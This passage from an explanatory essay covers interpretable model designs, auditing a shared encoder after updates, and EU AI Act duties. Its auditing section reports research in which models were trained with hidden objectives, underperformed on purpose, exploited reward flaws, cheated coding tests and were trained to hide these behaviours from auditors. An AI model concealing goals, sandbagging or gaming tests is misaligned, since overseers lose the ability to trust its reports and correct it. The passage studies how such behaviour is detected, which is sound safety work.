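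Small circuits can overlap. Two tasks could, for example, use the same neuron to detect quotation marks. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues also report that circuits for harder tasks still contain nodes with several functions. The company might therefore understand exactly how its sparse encoder detects a threat and still be unable to remove the circuit safely.

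In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights on ordinary text, rather than circuits for chosen tasks. They removed a weight, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most 25%.

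On new text, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably, compared with 9.6% in a second sparse model, 1.5% in a dense counterpart of that second model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. Sparsity clearly helped, but most of the sampled weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short explanation. The explanations also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

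Sparse models need much more computation than the other designs. According to Gao and colleagues, they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models improve the balance between ability and readability, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. OpenAI acknowledges in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

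A sparse model could still help to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that convert each model's hidden states into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A second experiment, on predicting colons, had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest training bridged models on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. The company could try the same with threats, which would cost much less than replacing its encoder.

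### Heads that see only named concepts

The designs so far leave people to work out what each part means. In a concept bottleneck, people choose the meanings first. The encoder $g$ turns an input into scores for a list of named concepts, and each head $f_t$ sees only those scores:

$$c = g(x), \qquad y_t = f_t(c).$$

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that people can then inspect the concepts and change them while the system is in use. If the company's abuse classifier flagged a joke, for example, a moderator could see that the score for "threat" was high, lower it, and check whether the flag disappeared.

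The names do not guarantee that the scores carry only what they describe. Suppose the encoder produces the following scores for "threat".

| Message | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Threat | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but a head can also use the exact score to identify the language of the message, although nothing on the list mentions language. Researchers call this leakage. If information about the language reduces a head's errors, joint training will reinforce such a code in the encoder, much as it reinforced the drift in the translation models' English.

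Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove this particular code, but it would also discard the encoder's confidence in each concept. Rounding might not be enough with a long list of concepts, because 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, and a pattern of small mistakes could carry extra information. The company could instead train the encoder on the concepts alone and freeze it before training the heads. Training would then not reward the encoder for leaking information to the heads, but its scores might still happen to differ by language, and a head could learn to use the difference. To check for leakage, the company could train one probe to predict the language from the encoder's scores and another to predict it from the true concept labels. If the first probe did better on new messages, the scores would contain information about the language that the true labels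 do not.

A strict bottleneck also has the opposite problem, since the heads lose any information that the list omits. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a design that adds a second, unnamed channel and uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from that channel. The heads can then use details that nobody named, but people have to interpret the unnamed channel like any other hidden state. Adversarial training is also an unreliable way to remove information, as Song and Shmatikov showed when they tried to hide who wrote tweets. Another design in the survey replaces each concept's score with a vector, which can express finer distinctions but leaves more room for leakage.

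*Caption Bottleneck Models* replaces the list of concepts chosen in advance with text. A frozen model describes an image in several captions, and a separate classifier predicts the image's label from the captions alone. Because the captioning model is frozen, training the classifier cannot turn the captions into a code that people can't read. As with text messages between models, an auditor can read exactly what the classifier received. But the classifier may still rely on something irrelevant in the captions, such as their length or style.

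Researchers are also trying to build bottlenecks into language models from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a recipe for a model's initial training, on the grounds that fine-tuning only restructures a representation that already exists. The recipe uses text annotated with concepts, and it adds up the concepts' contributions before a linear output layer. In simplified form, the model's score for a word $w$ is

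$$s_w = \sum_c z_c\,u_{c,w},$$

where $z_c$ is the activation of concept $c$ and $u_{c,w}$ is the effect of that concept on the word. Each term is the exact contribution of one concept, so there is no need to estimate it by ablation. This is a real advantage over a sparse autoencoder, which only approximates the hidden state. However, an exact contribution can still have a misleading name. If the activation for "threat" also reflects the language of the message, the sum will attribute the effect of the language to the threat.

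### Can readable designs compete?

Ngo claims that specifying the roles and interfaces of modules makes a system uncompetitive. Mixtures of experts are highly competitive, but they are weak evidence against this claim because nobody specifies what each expert does. The same is true of competing modules. These designs show that a network can have some recognisable structure with little loss of competitiveness, provided that people accept whatever structure training produces.

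An older multi-task model provides similar evidence. In *Interpretable Multi-task Learning with Shared Variable Embeddings*, Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk (2024) trained one model on 121 classification datasets. The model represented every input variable as a mixture of components from a shared set of 128, and the researchers could match some of these components to familiar concepts. Its best accuracy was 81.5%, the same as that of a version without shared components. A variant that used fewer components for each variable reached 81.9% but was less interpretable. This suggests a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though a very small one for these datasets.

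Weight-sparse transformers fit Ngo's prediction much better, since few developers would accept a hundredfold increase in computation. But they are meant to make the computation itself readable as well as the messages between modules, which is more ambitious than what he discussed. The extra computation they need is therefore a poor guide to how much a readable interface alone would need.

Concept bottlenecks test his claim most directly because people do specify what passes through them. How much a bottleneck reduces performance probably depends on the service. A short list of concepts might cover most of what the abuse classifier needs, whereas the translator needs nearly everything in a message. The company could put a bottleneck in front of the classifier and let the translator use the full vector. This would give one service a readable interface without requiring the shared encoder to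 be readable. The company would still have to check the bottleneck for leakage, and repeat the check whenever it retrained the encoder.

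## How can one service be audited when it depends on a shared representation?

An auditor can check one service without understanding the whole shared representation, because the service's output depends only on the information its head uses from that representation. But the auditor has to repeat the audit for each new version of the encoder, and needs records from the teams behind the other services. In controlled tests, tools for examining a model's internals have sometimes helped auditors, but well-designed input-output tests have helped more. EU law requires companies in a supply chain to share documentation and sometimes technical access, but none of these duties mentions internal representations.

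### Four different questions

Suppose the company updates its encoder, and the abuse classifier starts flagging more messages in French. An auditor could ask four questions about this:

- What does the classifier use? Removing the direction for French from the hidden state and rerunning the head would show whether the scores depend on it.
- What could the classifier use? A probe would show whether a different head could recover the language from the same vector.
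- What changed in the last version of the encoder? The auditor would have to compare the vectors that the old and new versions produce for the same messages.
- Which other services contributed to the change? This depends on how the company trained the update, so it requires training records.

The answers can differ. The old classifier may not have used the language even though a probe could detect it. Training for the translator may then have moved the direction for French, so the classifier's head now responds to part of it. An auditor who reports only that the encoder represents language has answered the second question, which matters for privacy but doesn't explain the new errors.

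The fourth question is the hardest. For a single small step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the classifier's score $s$ changes by about

$$\Delta s \approx -\eta \sum_t \nabla s\cdot g_t,$$

where $\nabla s$ is the gradient of the score and $g_t$ is the gradient of service $t$'s loss. Each term is one service's share of the change. The same sum works for losses, as in the earlier example of two conflicting gradients.

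To attribute a whole update this way, the company would need the gradients from every step, or enough saved versions to estimate them. Adam complicates the calculation because the size of each step depends on all the services' combined gradients. The company could instead repeat the update without the translator's errors and see whether the classifier still flags more French messages. That takes an extra training run for each service. It can also mislead if either of two services would have caused the change alone, because leaving out just one would make no difference.

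### What a linear head rules out

A simple head makes the first and third questions much easier. Suppose the classifier has a linear head with three outputs, for threats, harassment and spam, and the representation has 1,000 dimensions. The head's weights form a matrix $W$ with three rows, so it reads at most three directions. A change in the encoder that is perpendicular to all three cannot affect the classifier, whatever it does to the translator. If the head stays fixed, an update changes the outputs for a message $x$ by exactly

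$$W\big(h^{\text{new}}(x)-h^{\text{old}}(x)\big).$$

The company can calculate this for any message, even if nobody has labelled it.

The size of a change in the representation is a poor guide to its effect on a service. For example, suppose a representation has three dimensions and a head has one output and weights (1, 0, 0). The table compares two changes to the vector for one message. The last two columns show what happens if the company later uses different weights, or if it compares the new vector with a stored copy of the old one, (1, 0, 0).

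| Change in the vector | Length of the change | Effect with weights (1, 0, 0) | Effect with weights (0.8, 0.6, 0) | Cosine similarity to the stored vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.9, 0) | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With the current head, the smaller change has 25 times the effect of the larger one, so an auditor who investigated the largest changes first would start with the one that affects scores less. But even an effect of 0.02 can change decisions near a threshold. If the company flags every message that scores at least 0.80, adding 0.02 to all scores would also flag messages that used to score between 0.78 and 0.80. The auditor should therefore count changed decisions as well as measure changed scores.

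The auditor still has to work out what the direction means, but for this head there is only one to interpret.

The shortcut fails if the company retrains the head. With weights of (0.8, 0.6, 0), the change that used to be harmless has the larger effect. The company has to repeat the calculation after every retraining, because an audit of the old head gives little information about what a new one might use.

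It also fails if the company stores the vectors of known threats and flags any new message whose vector is similar. Cosine similarity depends on every coordinate, including those the head does not use. In the table, the first change lowers a message's similarity to its own stored vector from 1 to 0.75, while the second leaves it at 1. The company would have to recompute its stored vectors with the new encoder, which it can do only if it has kept the messages.

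For a deep head, the directions that matter depend on the message. Suppose the head computes

$$g(h)=h_1+\max(0,\,h_2-1),$$

and the old vector is (0.3, 0.2, 0). A small change in the second coordinate has no effect there, so a test based on the head's gradient would suggest ignoring that coordinate. But the change (0.02, 0.9, 0) takes the second coordinate to 1.1, past the point where the head starts to respond, and the output rises by 0.12 instead of 0.02. The translator's head has many such thresholds and reads a vector for every token. The company has to run it on both versions and compare the translations.

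### A sensible order for the checks

The company should start with the checks that need the least access, because their results show where to use the more expensive ones.

| Check | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Record versions and consumers | Training and deployment records, and a saved copy of the old encoder and heads |
| Rerun every service's tests | The ability to run both versions, and test messages with known answers |
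| Compare features | Hidden states from both versions for the same messages, and the weights of any linear heads |
| Intervene on suspected features | The ability to change hidden states while every service runs |
| Report what remains unexplained | The results of the other checks |

The company has to start by keeping records because it can't compare an update with a version it has overwritten. For each release, it should record the encoder's version, the data and services that contributed to training, and every service that reads the encoder's vectors or keeps copies of them. Access logs can help find the undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues warn about. The company should also record which weights, vectors or generated text the services share, since changes spread differently through each.

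The company should then run all three services' tests, including those for services it did not mean to change. It should compare individual results as well as averages, because an update can introduce new errors without changing the average. For example, the classifier might make 500 errors on 10,000 test messages both before and after an update, so its accuracy stays at 95%, even though 200 of the later errors are on messages it used to classify correctly. The company should also have a language model write many varied messages, run the old and new versions on them, and look at those whose outputs changed most. This can reveal problems that the existing tests weren't designed to find.

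Comparing features is worthwhile even if the tests find nothing, because a harmful feature can strengthen before behaviour changes, as the toxic persona feature did. An auditor can use a crosscoder to find candidate changes, then use the head's weights to see which of them could affect a linear service. An outside auditor could do this without the encoder's weights if the company supplied the hidden states, but would have to rely on the company to choose representative messages and supply the right hidden states for them.

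To test whether a suspected feature caused the change, the auditor can put its old direction back into the new hidden state:

$$h' = h^{\text{new}} - f_j\big(d_j^{\text{new}}-d_j^{\text{old}}\big).$$

Here $f_j$ is the feature's strength, and $d_j^{\text{old}}$ and $d_j^{\text{new}}$ are its directions in the two versions. If the feature matters, the scores of French messages should move back towards their old values. As a control, the auditor can make changes of the same size in random directions. The auditor should run every head on $h'$, because a correction that helps the classifier could harm the translator. If the company retrained the heads along with the encoder, the two versions may use different axes, and the auditor would first have to align them. For services that exchange caches, the auditor can swap in a cache from another message to test whether the cache's content matters.

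The audit report should give the unexplained part of the change as a number. Suppose the average threat score for French messages rose by 0.50, and restoring three features to their old directions lowers it by 0.35. The report should list the remaining 0.15 as unexplained, even if the three features have convincing labels. It should also list untested services and any consumers whose owners didn't supply results.

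### Do internal tools help auditors?

Researchers have tested this with auditing games, in which one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and auditors try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two games from 2025. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how training scored its answers. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of their tools from the effect of their skill. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who saw only inputs and outputs could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. In the similar game described earlier, natural language autoencoders helped an AI auditor, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

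AuditBench allows a much larger comparison, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a basic method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions directly.

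The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model being audited, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each tool. The table shows some of the overall results.

| What the auditor had in addition to chat | Success rate |
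|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Control over the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The model's predictions of what the user would write, with a helper | 53.2% |
| The model's continuations of plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's hidden states towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three conditions with a helper, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them and gave the auditor the results. When the auditor had to use the same techniques by itself, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the auditor never used it. The improvement therefore depended on generating and running varied inputs automatically.

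Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that used the model's internal activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's hidden states directly into predicted words. For models trained on documents and given basic training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations and given the same basic training, the rate stayed at about 34%. For models given the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

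Those differences nearly cancel out, so the internal tools had almost no effect on average. But steering towards honesty caused much of the drop in success, because it made models admit to faults they did not have and sent the auditor after false leads. Judging from the published figures, the other four tools raised success by about 3 points on average.

Internal tools could help much more with particular behaviours. One model expressed scepticism towards AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with either of two of the tools with helpers. The researchers had used this model and 11 others to develop their tools, so these results may somewhat overstate how well the tools work. None of the internal tools helped with a model that gave Anthropic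 researchers only positive feedback, but the auditor discovered that behaviour in almost every run with the predictions of what users would write.

The auditor also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming competition problems, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable auditor might do better with the same features.

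The company would have an advantage over these auditors because it could compare its new encoder with the old one. Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, gave an agent the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. But these models had each learned one narrow behaviour, which may leave clearer traces than an update trained on three services at once.

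The most successful tools would not work directly on the abuse classifier, because it returns a score instead of continuing a text. The company can still copy what made them effective by automatically generating many varied messages. I expect that doing this and comparing the two versions would find more problems than starting with a dictionary of features, though nobody has tested this on a shared encoder.

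### Who needs to know what

*Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes three kinds of audit. Governance audits examine the processes of the organisation that develops a model, model audits test the model itself, and application audits test products built on it. The paper argues that these audits provide effective assurance only when coordinated, and suggests that developers of such products could also undergo governance audits.

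A governance audit would check whether the company keeps the records described above and whether anyone can stop an update that harms another service. A model audit would examine the encoder, and application audits would examine the three services in use. If the auditors worked separately, the model auditor could find a changed feature without knowing that the classifier depends on it, and the classifier's auditor could find new errors without knowing that the encoder had changed.

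Before releasing an update, the encoder's team should tell every service's team what data the update used, which features changed and which failures the encoder's team already knows about. Each service's team should tell the encoder's team which layers its head uses, whether the service stores vectors, and which test results got worse. The auditors need both sets of information. When all the teams work for one company, managers can require them to share it. When one company supplies the encoder to another, a contract or a law has to require it.

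### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies, called downstream providers, can build into their own systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and strengthened some of the duties between suppliers. The table shows the main relevant duties and powers.

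| Who provides it | Who receives it | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Downstream providers | A standard set of documentation |
| Supplier of a model or component | Provider of a high-risk system | Information, technical access and assistance, as set out in a written agreement |
| Original provider of a system | Company that takes over as the provider of a high-risk system | Documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access |
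| Provider of a general-purpose model | European Commission, on request | Access to the model for an evaluation |

The standard documentation applies most widely. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex XII*, it must cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and information about the training data, such as its type and origin. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* explains that, under the EU's voluntary code of practice, model providers should give downstream providers these details without waiting for a request. If the company bought its encoder, it would learn the model's size and roughly what data went into it. The list does not include hidden states, features or how the representation differs from the last version.

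The duties in the second and third rows go further, but they apply to high-risk systems, a legal category based mainly on a system's purpose. A filter for ordinary messages would probably not qualify, but one that an employer used to monitor staff might. For high-risk systems, the supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models.

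The third row applies, for example, when a company makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose. The original provider must then cooperate, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The Omnibus added breaches of both duties to the list of offences that can lead to fines, but the duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

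Technical access could include access to hidden states if a provider could not comply without it. But the European Parliament and Council did not require this, and a supplier could argue that access for ordinary testing is enough. The standard is what the "generally acknowledged state of the art" allows, and the evidence from auditing games makes it hard to claim that internal tools are already essential to a competent audit.

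The law comes closest to addressing internal representations in *Article 92* (European Commission), which allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when other information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the Commission may request, including the model's weights and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". An evaluator with that access could fit probes and carry out ablations. The Commission may also demand the same access as the provider's employees. These rules have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

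So the Commission can require a provider to expose internal representations, but the provider has no duty to interpret them or to show them to its customers. The company could not use this power to find out why its classifier had changed.

If the same company developed both the model and the services, the duties between suppliers would not help, because there would be no second company to inform. The Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can order the provider to give access to the systems, explain them, and keep data and documents needed for an assessment. An order to keep records could preserve what an auditor needs to compare versions. However, an encoder trained for only three language tasks may not count as a general-purpose model. National authorities would then generally supervise the systems built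 on it.

An update can also affect whether the rules apply. High-risk systems already on the market when the new duties take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing a shared encoder counts as such a change when the service's own head stays the same. A company that could show that the update barely changed the head's inputs would have a better argument that the replacement is not a significant change.

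None of these duties clearly covers the fourth audit question. Information about training data might reveal that a supplier had used another customer's messages, but the supplier does not have to document how training for that customer changed the representation. A company that buys an encoder should therefore ask for a contract that gives it notice before each update, continued access to the old version while it runs its tests, and hidden states from both versions for messages it chooses.
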